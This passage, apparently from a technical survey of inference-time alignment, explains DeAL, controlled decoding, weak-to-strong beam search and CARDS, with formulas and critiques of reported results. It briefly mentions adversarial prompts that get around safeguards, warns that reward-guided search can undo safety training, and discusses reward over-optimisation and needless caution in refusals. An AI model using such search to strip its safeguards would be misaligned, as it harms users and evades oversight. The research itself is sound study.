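With the harmlessness reward, every rated response to HarmfulQ was harmless, but only 23% of responses to the helpfulness prompts were helpful, compared with 33% for the base model. If there were 30 prompts, that is a difference of only three responses, so the reward may not have made the model much less helpful. The contrast with the helpfulness reward is clearer, since that reward raised helpfulness to 77% but lowered the share of harmless responses on HarmfulQ to 20%, less than half the base model's share. Each reward model appears to have steered the search towards the quality it scored at the expense of the other.

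A harmless response can also be untrue. In one example, a user asked whether some people enjoy a particular sexual practice. The base model correctly answered yes, but DeAL with the joint reward answered "I don't think so."

Reranking uses the same reward models, but only to select from several complete responses produced by beam search. On HarmfulQ, this did no better than the base model. Huang and colleagues explain that good candidates are harder to find late in generation, after the response has gone wrong. Beam search may be part of the reason, because the responses it returns often differ by only a few words, which leaves little to choose from. Best-of-n, whose samples vary more, would have been a stronger baseline, but the experiment did not include it.

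The experiment also doesn't show how well the reward models judge unfinished text, because the preprint doesn't give the lookahead depth for these tests. The lookahead may usually have reached the end of the response, so that the reward models scored complete responses like those they were trained on, or they may often have scored fragments.

### Weighing two rewards

Because DeAL applies rewards during generation, a user can rebalance them without retraining the base model. Huang and colleagues tested weighted sums of the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards. With three quarters of the weight on harmlessness, 100% of responses to HarmfulQ were harmless and 34% of responses to the helpfulness prompts were helpful. Equal weights gave 77% harmless and 48% helpful, and putting most of the weight on helpfulness gave 43% harmless and 67% helpful.

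None of these mixtures matched the joint reward model, which reached 100% and 67%. This is probably because a model trained on both kinds of comparison can learn to reward refusals of malicious requests and useful answers to other requests. A weighted sum uses the same weights for every request. In the published examples, equal weights were enough to get a refusal to a question about buying stolen goods, but a question about the benefits of joining a neo-Nazi organisation required three quarters of the weight on harmlessness. A fixed weight high enough for the second question could make the model needlessly cautious on other requests.

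*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* addresses this problem by intervening less often. The method trains a value function for safety, a classifier that predicts from the text so far how safe the complete response is likely to be. The base model then samples as usual, but only from tokens whose predicted safety is above a threshold. This is meant to change responses that would have been safe anyway as little as possible, whereas DeAL adds its reward to the score of every token.

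### DeAL compared with training

Huang and colleagues also compared DeAL with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the joint reward model for both. They used the smaller Dolly-v2-3B as the base model because they had limited computing power.

| Method | Harmless on HarmfulQ | Helpful on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| RLHF | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DeAL | 0.83 | 0.53 |
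| RLHF and DeAL | 0.93 | 0.70 |

If each set again had 30 prompts, DeAL produced one more harmless response than RLHF and five fewer helpful ones. The two are about equal on harmlessness, and RLHF may be better on helpfulness. Using both gave four more harmless responses than RLHF alone and the same number of helpful ones. This result is promising but not firm. One plausible explanation is that RLHF makes good openings more probable, so more of them appear among the $k$ candidates, much as the alignment prompt did for short summaries.

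Unlike RLHF, DeAL also slows generation, because it repeats its lookahead for every token. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues leave faster versions for future work. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they call DeAL largely complementary to existing alignment methods.

On adversarial prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards, raters judged 73% of responses harmless with DeAL and the harmlessness reward, compared with 20% with a safety prompt. Huang and colleagues warn that the same kind of search can also undo safeguards a model learned in training.

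### A version that keeps its lookahead

Software called DeAL may run a different search. IBM's AISteer360 toolkit, which cites Huang and colleagues as its source, has a DeAL component that works in blocks of four tokens by default. It uses beam search to propose eight continuations of the text, scores them with the reward function, keeps the best four and extends each in the next round.

The toolkit uses a block length of 4 with no separate lookahead, so the four tokens it generates before scoring become part of the response. The original method adds one token at a time and discards the lookahead, which was 32 tokens long in the keyword and summary experiments. The toolkit also ranks continuations by reward alone. The base model's probabilities influence which continuations beam search proposes, but not which ones the toolkit keeps.

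This reduces the computation per token but makes the search more dependent on the reward function's scores for unfinished text. The toolkit's code compares scores from every round, including those of unfinished texts, so it can return a fragment from an early round if nothing later scored higher. This contradicts the documentation, which says that the toolkit returns the highest-scoring complete response.

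## Blockwise best-of-K in controlled decoding

Controlled decoding, introduced by Mudgal and colleagues, uses a trained value function, or prefix scorer, in place of DeAL's lookahead. The scorer evaluates an unfinished response without generating more text. The team, mostly from Google, released a preprint in 2023 and published a revised version at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024.

Tokenwise controlled decoding uses the scorer to adjust the probability of every possible next token. The blockwise version samples several candidates for the next block of text and keeps the one with the highest score, which amounts to running best-of-n repeatedly on short stretches of a response.

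### Steering one token at a time

The tokenwise version applies the trade between reward and drift to a single token. Given the text so far, it looks for the next-token distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\left(\sum_{z} \pi(z)\, V(x, y_{\le t}, z) - V(x, y_{\le t})\right) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $z$ ranges over the vocabulary. The expression in brackets is the advantage, the amount by which the expected reward rises if $\pi$ picks the next token instead of the base model. It is zero when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$ in the trade for whole responses.

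The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{\le t},\, z)}$$

To see why, let $q$ be the right-hand side, normalized to sum to 1. The objective then equals $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = q$ and positive otherwise, so the objective is maximized at $\pi = q$.

Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and their values are 1 and 2 respectively. With $\lambda = 1$, the first token goes from being twice as likely as the second to about three quarters as likely.

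This is the best choice for one token if the base model writes everything after it, but it is not generally the best for the whole response, because the search also influences later tokens. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Q♯* and show that the solution for the whole response weights each token by the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over its completions, instead of by $e^{\lambda V}$, which uses only the average reward.

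Controlled decoding and the whole-response solution can differ a lot. Suppose that every completion of token A earns a reward of 2, while completions of token B earn 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both tokens have an expected reward of 2, so controlled decoding leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$, the whole-response solution multiplies B's probability relative to A's by nearly four, because later steering can favour the completions that earn 4. Zhou and colleagues trained a scorer for the whole-response solution and report higher accuracy with less drift than controlled decoding on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a path-finding puzzle, the two methods did about equally well.

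### Two ways to train the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues trained two kinds of prefix scorer, and the difference between them affects the results.

CD-FUDGE, named after an earlier method for controlled generation, trains a scorer to predict a response's final reward from each of its prefixes. If a training response received a reward of 2, the target is 2 after the first token, after the second, and so on. Responses that share a prefix may have different rewards, so the scorer should learn to predict their average. The targets are correct on average if the base model wrote the training responses, but they are noisy because each comes from a single completion.

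CD-Q uses the recursion for the value function, so the target for an opening is the weighted average of the scorer's own predictions for its one-token extensions. The actual reward enters only at the end token, and training passes it back to earlier tokens. The target therefore covers every possible next token instead of relying on the one that happened to follow. CD-Q can also train the scorer on responses that the base model did not write. However, the targets are little better than guesses early in training, and Mudgal and colleagues suggest starting with the CD-FUDGE targets to speed up learning.

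### Choosing a block

The blockwise version samples $K$ blocks of $M$ tokens independently from the base model and keeps

$$z^* = \arg\max_{k = 1, \dots, K} V\big(x, y_{\le t}, z^{(k)}\big)$$

It appends that block to the response and repeats until it accepts a block with an end token.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the response so far is "Act quickly and". With $K = 4$ and short blocks, one step might look like this (the text and the values are invented):

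| Sampled block | Predicted final reward |
|---|---|
| blot the stain with a clean, dry cloth | 3.4 |
| blot it with a cloth, then rub in | 1.2 |
| soak the jumper in very hot water | −1.1 |
| pour some bleach on the stain, which | −2.0 |

The search keeps the first block and discards the other three. It then samples four new blocks that continue "Act quickly and blot the stain with a clean, dry cloth". A response of six blocks would take 24 samples.

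As in IBM's toolkit, the base model's probabilities affect which blocks are sampled but not which one the search keeps. If all four blocks had recommended bleach, the search would still have kept the highest-scoring one.

With an exact value function, choosing the best of $K$ blocks never lowers the expected final reward at any step. A randomly sampled block has, on average, the same value as the text before it, and the best of $K$ blocks is at least as good as a random one. With a learned scorer this guarantee no longer holds, since the search may keep a block only because its score is too high.

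### How much the blocks add up to

Each selection is a small best-of-n, so the drift from one block is at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$. KL divergence adds up along a sequence, which gives a bound for the whole response:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil \frac{|y|}{M} \right\rceil\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response, so the last factor is the expected number of blocks. Beirami and colleagues prove this version of the bound. With $K = 4$, each block contributes at most 0.64 nats, so the bound for a 128-token response in blocks of 32 is 2.55 nats. With $K = 32$, the bound for the same response is 9.99 nats, almost exactly the largest value at which Mudgal and colleagues compare methods.

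The average is over the responses that the search produces, not those of the base model, so the bound is higher when the search favours long responses.

As with ordinary best-of-n, this is only an upper bound because samples can repeat, and short blocks make repeats much more likely. If each block is a single token and the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the four samples will usually be identical. The true drift at that point is at most about 0.025 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Text contains many such predictable points, such as the second half of a name, so the bound can be far too high for very short blocks. It should be much tighter for blocks of 32 tokens, which rarely repeat word for word.

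Mudgal and colleagues use these formulas to place best-of-n and the blockwise methods on their plots of reward against KL. Both curves may therefore overstate the drift, making the methods look slightly worse than they are compared with trained models.

### Response length

In the first experiment, the reward was $\log(T/1024)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, so longer responses received higher rewards. A program can measure length exactly, so the reward has no errors for the search to exploit. Any failure therefore comes from the scorer or the search.

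The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and the prefix scorers started from the same model. The prompts came from Reddit conversations, and the blocks were 32 tokens long. Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods with best-of-n and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they used to train the base model to produce longer responses.

For a given amount of drift, best-of-n produced longer responses than PPO. Tokenwise control with either scorer also beat PPO. Blockwise control with CD-Q matched best-of-n with far fewer samples, and $K = 6$ did as well as best-of-50.

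Blockwise control with CD-FUDGE did clearly worse. When Mudgal and colleagues had both scorers predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, which they suspect explains its worse results. This is plausible, since choosing the maximum of several noisy scores tends to select the ones with the largest errors.

Selecting by block saves so many samples here because no single sample has to get past every block by chance. Suppose that each block has a 50% chance of ending the response. A single response then gets past six blocks with probability 1/64, and the chance that at least one of 50 responses does so is 54%. Blockwise selection with $K = 6$ fails to get past a block only if all six candidates end the response, which also has probability 1/64, so its chance of getting past six blocks in a row is 91%.

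*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes this effect more generally, using a reward that is the average of separate scores for independent parts of a sequence. Choosing each part separately then has a large advantage over choosing among whole sequences, and the advantage grows with the length of the sequence. These assumptions are a deliberate simplification. The parts of a real response depend on each other, so a good set-up and a good punchline chosen separately may not make a funny joke, and the reward is rarely a sum of separate scores.

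Part of the saving also comes from spreading the drift across blocks. For a response of three blocks, $K = 6$ allows up to 2.88 nats of drift in total, nearly the same as the 2.93 nats for best-of-50.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries

Mudgal and colleagues then used rewards learned from human preferences. For dialogue, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, which Huang and colleagues also used. For summarization, they trained another on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Both reward models were the size of PaLM 2-XXS.

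PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, was the judge for the win rate against the base model. This guards against one kind of over-optimisation, because the judge does not share all the errors of the small reward model.

However, the judge's instructions did not closely match the tasks. The judge had to choose the response that was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", a list that omits harmlessness. The instructions for summaries used the same list and did not mention accuracy or coverage of the post's main points.

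On both tasks, blockwise control reached a higher win rate than the trained baselines for a given amount of drift. But it did not match best-of-n, although it had done so on length.

The most likely reason is that the prefix scorers are less accurate than the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues measured how often each model gave the higher score to the human-preferred response in pairs from the HH-RLHF test set. The reward model did so for 71% of pairs and both prefix scorers for about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scorers' advantage over guessing was therefore only around three fifths of the reward model's.

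The responses in this test were complete. The value of a complete response is by definition its reward, so a perfectly trained prefix scorer would have matched the reward model. The gap of eight percentage points therefore comes from imperfect training. When scoring a partial response, the scorer also has to predict how the response will end. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient, and attribute the weak results to noise in the training data. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses the reward model directly.

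The 2023 preprint contains an earlier experiment on safety alone, with the same outcome. Blockwise control improved safety substantially and tokenwise control hardly at all, but neither matched best-of-n. The experiment used one reward model for steering and a larger, independently trained one for evaluation. At a steering strength of 0.10, tokenwise CD-Q raised the average safety score by 6.6% according to the steering model, but lowered it by 5.2% according to the evaluation model. At a strength of 2.0, the evaluation score was 27% below the base model's. The results at low strengths are noisy (at 0.20 the evaluation score rose by 2.3%), but the fall at high strength looks like over-optimisation, which Mudgal and colleagues think may be part of the explanation. They warn that a method meant to make responses safer can make them less safe.

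Tokenwise control surprisingly did worse, even though it, unlike the blockwise rule, is derived from the tradeoff between reward and drift. This may be because tokenwise control uses the scorer to reweight every token in the vocabulary, so a large error on an unlikely token can lead to text that the base model would almost never produce. Blockwise control chooses only among texts that the base model has produced, and it uses the scorer once per block.

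### Combining rewards

A user can add prefix scorers together without retraining them. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so if $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the value functions for two rewards, $a V_1 + b V_2$ is exactly the value function for the reward $a r_1 + b r_2$. (This shortcut is not available for the quantity that Zhou and colleagues train, because the average of an exponential does not split up in this way.)

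In the preprint, Mudgal and colleagues combined the scorers for safety and length. Adding weight to length made the responses longer and lowered the win rate on safety. With no weight on length, best-of-n made responses about three times as long, while blockwise selection barely changed their length. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that the safety reward model gave longer responses spuriously high scores. If so, some of best-of-n's lead on safety may be due to the length of its responses, although they did not test this.

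### Other base models and DPO

When Mudgal and colleagues attached a scorer to a base model not used in its training, the benefits carried over without further tuning. The scorer could have been wrong about the new model, because a value function averages over one base model's completions. For example, a stronger model might continue well from an opening that a weaker one would continue badly.

The blockwise rule should be quite tolerant of such a change because it uses only the ranking of the blocks. It would choose the same block if the scorer underestimated every reward by two points or got the scale wrong. In tokenwise control, by contrast, a scorer that doubled all the differences in value would have the same effect as doubling $\lambda$.

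Mudgal and colleagues also combined blockwise control with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They applied blockwise CD-Q, without retraining the scorer, to four DPO models that had drifted from the original model by different amounts. The combination reached a win rate of about 70% with as few as four samples per block, while blockwise control on the original model needed 32 for a similar win rate.

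This agrees with the DeAL experiment that combined search with RLHF. In both cases, the reason may be that training makes good candidates more common. The eightfold saving applies only to text generation and does not account for the additional DPO training.

The drift of the combined method is less certain. Mudgal and colleagues estimated it by adding the blockwise bound to the drift of the DPO model. An exact calculation would use the DPO model's drift on the responses the search selects rather than on its typical responses. If the search tends to select responses that DPO had made much more likely, the estimate could be too low.

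### Comparisons at equal throughput

Throughput is the amount of finished text a system produces per unit of computation. Blockwise control and best-of-n have similar throughput for the same number of samples $K$, because each generates $K$ tokens for every token it keeps. For a response of 128 tokens and $K = 4$, both generate about 512 tokens. Scoring adds some computation, and it adds more for blockwise control, which scores four candidates per block rather than four per response.

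Best-of-n cannot show the user anything until all its responses are complete. The blockwise version can display its first block after $M$ tokens and continue from there, so it can be used in a chat window where text appears as the model generates it.

Holding throughput fixed also changes which method looks better. With $K = 4$ and four blocks, the blockwise version can drift up to 2.55 nats, while best-of-4 is limited to 0.64. Best-of-n would need about 34 samples to reach the same limit. A plot of win rate against drift does not show this difference in compute, so best-of-n can look better on the plot and still need more compute to reach a particular win rate. Whether the extra drift improves the response depends on the scorer. The figure of 32 samples per block for a 70% win rate suggests that the extra drift did not improve responses very much on helpfulness and harmlessness.

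### The claim of ten times fewer samples

Beirami and colleagues write that blockwise selection "generally" achieves a similar tradeoff between reward and drift with ten times fewer samples. (Ahmad Beirami is an author of both papers.) The best support is the length experiment, where 6 samples per block matched the results of 50 complete responses, with about eight times fewer samples.

Response length is a favourable case because the reward has no noise, CD-Q learned to predict it well, and a response becomes long one block at a time. On the preference tasks, where the reward is noisy and the scorers lost much of the reward model's accuracy, blockwise control did not reach the trade-off that best-of-n achieved, so one cannot say how many samples it saved for the same result. The length result shows what the method can do with an accurate scorer, but "generally" is too strong for the evidence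 so far.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports an independent test of controlled decoding on Llama3-8B-Instruct, a larger open model, using 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and greedy selection. The responses were no better than the base model's, and the researchers concluded that the value function had failed to give a meaningful estimate of the final reward. They tried a range of learning rates and model architectures, including an architecture that had worked in their other tests, where Qwen-3-8B had written the training responses.

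## Chunk-level beam search guided by small models

Controlled decoding requires a trained value function, and the training can fail. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step by scoring blocks with a small language model tuned on human preferences and the same model before tuning. A large frozen base model writes the blocks, and the search keeps those to which the tuned model assigns a higher probability than the untuned one does. Many such pairs of small models are already public, so a user may not need to train anything.

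### The score and the three settings

The score of a response so far is

$$s(y_{\le t}) = \log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)$$

This is the implicit reward applied to unfinished text. A score of 2 means that the tuned model is about seven times as likely as the untuned one to write the text. (TreeBoN later used a weighted version.)

Zhou and colleagues call the search procedure chunk-level beam search. It has three settings: the number of beams $W$, which are the unfinished responses it keeps; the number of successors $K$ that it samples for each beam; and the block length $M$. It starts with $W$ copies of the prompt and repeats these steps:

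1. The base model samples $K$ blocks of $M$ tokens for each beam, which gives $WK$ candidates.
2. The small models score the whole text of each candidate.
3. The search keeps the $W$ candidates with the highest scores.

A finished response remains a candidate, and its score no longer changes. When all $W$ responses have finished, the search returns the one with the best score.

Some settings reproduce simpler methods:

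| Beams $W$ | Successors $K$ | Block length $M$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n$ | whole response | best-of-n with the implicit reward |
| 1 | several | fixed number of tokens | blockwise selection as in controlled decoding, with a different score |
| several | whole vocabulary | 1 | ordinary beam search, maximising the implicit reward |

If each block is a whole response, extra beams only add samples, so four beams with four successors each are equivalent to best-of-16. With shorter blocks, extra beams let the search keep a partial response that does not have the highest score at a given step.

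As in blockwise controlled decoding, only the limited number of samples keeps the search close to the base model. Zhou and colleagues warn that more candidates and shorter blocks steer more strongly but can cause more drift and over-optimisation.

### One step with two beams

Suppose a user asks how to turn down a friend who wants to borrow money. The search has two beams, "I value our friendship," and "Sorry," and it samples two short blocks to continue each one. The text and log-probabilities in this example are invented.

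| Beam | Sampled block | Tuned model | Untuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I value our friendship, | but I can't lend you money | −14.2 | −16.5 | 2.3 |
| I value our friendship, | so stop asking me for things | −20.6 | −19.8 | −0.8 |
| Sorry, | I can't help this time | −11.9 | −13.6 | 1.7 |
| Sorry, | you never pay me back | −14.7 | −14.1 | −0.6 |

The log-probabilities cover the whole response so far, including the beam. The search keeps the two polite refusals and samples two continuations of each.

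Ranking by the tuned model's log-probability alone would have put "Sorry, I can't help this time" first, since it is the most probable text. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probability removes the advantage of short, common phrases and leaves the effect of the tuning.

In this step, one candidate survives from each beam, but both survivors could have come from the same beam. If "so stop asking me for things" had scored 1.9, both would have begun with "I value our friendship," and the search would have permanently dropped the other opening.

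### Why the difference works as a partial score

Suppose the tuned model makes the ideal trade between a reward $r$ and drift from the untuned model. Then

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all responses that begin with it. Adding up both sides over those responses gives

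$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{untuned}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{untuned}}}\left[e^{r(x,[y_{\le t},\,z])/\beta}\right]$$

where $z$ is a random completion by the untuned model. Now define the optimal value function as

$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{untuned}}}\left[e^{r(x,[y_{\le t},\,z])/\beta}\right]$$

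For an empty response, the average is $Z(x)$, so $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. Taking logarithms of the previous equation then gives

$$\beta\, s(y_{\le t}) = V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x)$$

The score is therefore the change in optimal value since the prompt, divided by $\beta$. Since $\beta$ and $V^*(x)$ are the same for every candidate, ranking by score is the same as ranking by optimal value. Zhou and colleagues reach this result token by token. Each token's log-probability difference is the change in value it causes, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum. For a complete response, $V^*$ is the reward, so the search can compare finished and unfinished responses.

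Unlike the value function in controlled decoding, $V^*$ assumes that the tuned model writes the rest of the response. If the probabilities in the ibuprofen example are those of the untuned model and $\beta = 1$, $V^*$ is about 1.5 for opening A and 4.7 for opening B, compared with expected rewards of −0.2 and 3.8. Opening A gains more because the tuned model would follow it with the good ending 93% of the time, but B still has the higher value.

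Zhou and colleagues argue that short-sightedness is less of a problem for beam search here, because the score halfway through already takes the likely endings into account. Beam search is known for being short-sighted because a high score halfway through is usually a poor guide to the final one.

### When the tuned model is not optimal

A real tuned model is only approximately optimal for the preferences in its training data. The equation still holds, but for the reward $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{tuned}}/\pi_{\text{untuned}})$ on complete responses. Any tuned model is exactly optimal for this reward, and the partial scores are its correct optimal values. However, this reward does not fully match what people want. If tuning also taught the small model to open with flattery, the search will favour flattering openings, and scoring the complete response with the same two models will not reveal the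 mistake.

Another gap remains even when the small model is optimal, because $V^*$ estimates how well the small tuned model would continue, but the large base model writes the rest. The search could discard the opening of a difficult explanation because it scores low, even though the large model might correctly finish what the small one would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not achieve the predicted value.

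Even an exact optimal value function $V^*$ does not guarantee that the search finds the highest reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which greedy decoding and beam search both fail with an exact $V^*$. The problem disappears as $\beta$ approaches zero, because $V^*$ then approaches the reward of the best possible completion. With a larger $\beta$, an opening with many decent completions can outrank one with a single excellent but rare completion.

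### Sentiment and summaries

Zhou and colleagues first tested the search on writing positive continuations of film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. For each task, a "gold" reward model replaced human raters. It labelled the preference data and scored the final outputs, but the search never used it directly. The small models were versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from before and after DPO, and they steered the larger GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

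The search used four beams, four successors and blocks of five tokens. The baselines included best-of-16 with the same implicit reward and emulated fine-tuning, which adds a multiple of the small models' log-probability difference to the large model's log-probability for every possible next token. Emulated fine-tuning requires all the models to share a vocabulary, so it did not work with the Llama models. Chunk-level beam search works without a shared vocabulary because the small models can split the generated text into their own tokens.

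On summaries, the search beat the other decoding methods by a wide margin and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the large models. In most cases, the tuned GPT-2 improved a large model that was already better than it at this task. On sentiment, emulated fine-tuning did best where it was applicable, with its strength chosen from five values. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing individual words, such as "hate" to "love", is often enough to change the sentiment.

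In one published example, the small models' implicit reward ranked a poor complete response highest. Llama-2-7B had to continue a review that began "While I don't consider myself". An ordinary sample received a gold reward of 2.04, while best-of-16 used the implicit reward to choose a lukewarm review that scored −1.65. Chunk-level beam search produced a review that praised "a fantastic remake" and scored 4.89. A single example does not establish how often the implicit reward fails in this way.

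The best settings also differed between tasks. With 16 candidates per step, the best setup was one beam with 16 successors for sentiment and eight beams with two successors each for summaries. Shorter blocks improved results for sentiment, while an intermediate length worked best for summaries. Keeping several beams probably matters more for summaries because the value of an early sentence depends on what the rest of the summary covers.

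### Following instructions

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with its own, and the win rates correct for response length. Zhou and colleagues used two published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, without further training.

| Base model | Alone | Best-of-n, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-n, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
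|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The search used 16 candidates per step for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others, and best-of-n used the same number of complete responses for each model. Chunks were 30 tokens long, except for GPT-3.5.

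The search beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Sampling error can move a win rate near 20% by one or two points, so some of these gaps could be due to chance, but the consistency makes a real advantage likely. Emulated fine-tuning made little difference to the Llama-2 models, and ordinary beam search without the small models did not reliably help.

The tuned small models won only 13.2% (Zephyr) and 9.5% (Tulu) of comparisons. The untuned Tulu model won 9.0%, barely less than the tuned one, yet using the pair to guide Llama-3-70B-Instruct raised its win rate by almost five points. A small model's own win rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it helps the search. The search depends on tuning having shifted the small model's probability towards better responses, while the large model supplies the knowledge and wording.

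The search needs samples from the base model but not its probabilities, so it could use GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which was available only through an interface that returns text. The interface did not store earlier computation, so the model had to process the whole text again for every block. Zhou and colleagues therefore used blocks of 100 tokens, which leave few chances to select among candidates.

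They write that the search "significantly" outperformed best-of-n on this model, but the gaps were only 0.5 and 1.2 points. Without the length correction, the gaps shrink to about 0.1 points, or roughly one prompt in 805. The experiment shows that guidance from small models can improve a text-only model, but not that selecting by block is much better than best-of-n.

### Keeping the beams but changing the score

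Chunk-level beam search can also use a score other than the implicit reward. A follow-up paper by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compared the implicit reward with a value function trained by the method that Mudgal and colleagues call CD-FUDGE. Both versions used two beams, two successors per beam and 30-token blocks.

The trained value function gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the implicit reward in all eight comparisons. In the four fairest, which used the same training data and the same small model (Llama-2-7B) for both scores, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 4.0 points. The largest was for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which rose from 22.8% to 26.8%. The implicit reward worked better when the scores were used to adjust individual tokens. Liu and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this reversal.

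With the trained value function, the search also beat best-of-4 in every case. Both methods used the same number of samples, whereas the less favourable comparison by Mudgal and colleagues was made at equal drift.

A later variant replaces the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with eight beams, eight successors and 30-token blocks. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) includes it as a baseline. The variant doesn't need a pair of tuned and untuned models, but the argument that the partial score is a value function no longer applies.

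The search did not consistently outperform best-of-n sampling. On HH-RLHF dialogues with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a higher average reward than best-of-64 (3.67 against 3.50), but GPT-4 judged 66% of its responses at least as good as the base model's, against 70% for best-of-64. That four-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. On GSM8K, the search sampled 64 blocks per step but solved fewer problems than best-of-16, both with a one-billion-parameter model (57.5% against 63.5%) and with a three-billion-parameter one (65.5% against 70.5%).

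Xie and colleagues attribute such failures to reward models that have learned to score only complete responses. Retraining the reward model on shortened responses raised the search's accuracy to 61.0% and 68.0%, still below best-of-16 with the original reward model.

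## Accepting or resampling one segment at a time

Blockwise selection and chunk-level beam search generate a fixed number of candidates at every step, even if the first is good enough. Rejection sampling generates one candidate at a time and stops at the first that passes a test. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to short segments of text. Its method, CARDS, needs only a base model and an ordinary reward model.

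### From whole responses to segments

Rejection sampling can draw from a distribution that a program cannot sample directly, such as the ideal trade between reward and drift. The base model writes a complete response $y$, and the program accepts it with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that any response can get. If the program rejects the response, the base model writes another. Because the chance of acceptance is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, the accepted responses follow the ideal distribution exactly.

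The difficulty is the number of attempts. With $\beta = 0.7$, a response that scores 3 points below the maximum has a 1.4% chance of acceptance. If most responses are like that, the program has to generate about 70 full responses to get one accepted. Working in shorter steps discards less text per rejection. But *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that exact sampling still takes many proposals at every step, and that the number becomes prohibitive when the reward has a strong influence.

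CARDS replaces $r_{\max}$ with a lower threshold and accepts every segment that reaches it, which reduces the number of attempts but makes the sampling inexact. A segment that scores 3 points above the threshold is no more likely to be accepted than one that only just reaches it, whereas best-of-$K$ would always pick the higher-scoring segment.

### Where a segment ends

A block of fixed length can stop in the middle of a phrase. CARDS instead ends a segment where the base model becomes unsure what to write next. It measures this with the entropy of the next-token distribution,

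$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and 3 nats if it is choosing evenly among about 20 tokens. When $H_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau_u$, the segment ends with the previous token. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 3.0 for Llama-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B. They recommend a value that divides a response into 5 to 10 segments, with a cap on segment length of, for example, 32 tokens.

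The rule relies on models usually being confident within a phrase and less so at the start of the next one. In advice about a noisy dog, the model is almost certain to continue "Talk to your" with "neighbour", but the sentence after that could begin in many ways. Ending the segment before that next sentence lets the reward model score a complete thought, and Li and colleagues report that these scores agree better with the scores of the finished responses. It probably also makes resampling more productive, because each new segment starts where the base model has several plausible options.

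### A threshold that rises with the text

The reward that CARDS asks for depends on the length $t$ of the text so far:

$$\tau_r(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}\,(r^* - r_0), \qquad r_0 = (1 - \alpha)\, r(x) + \alpha\, r^*$$

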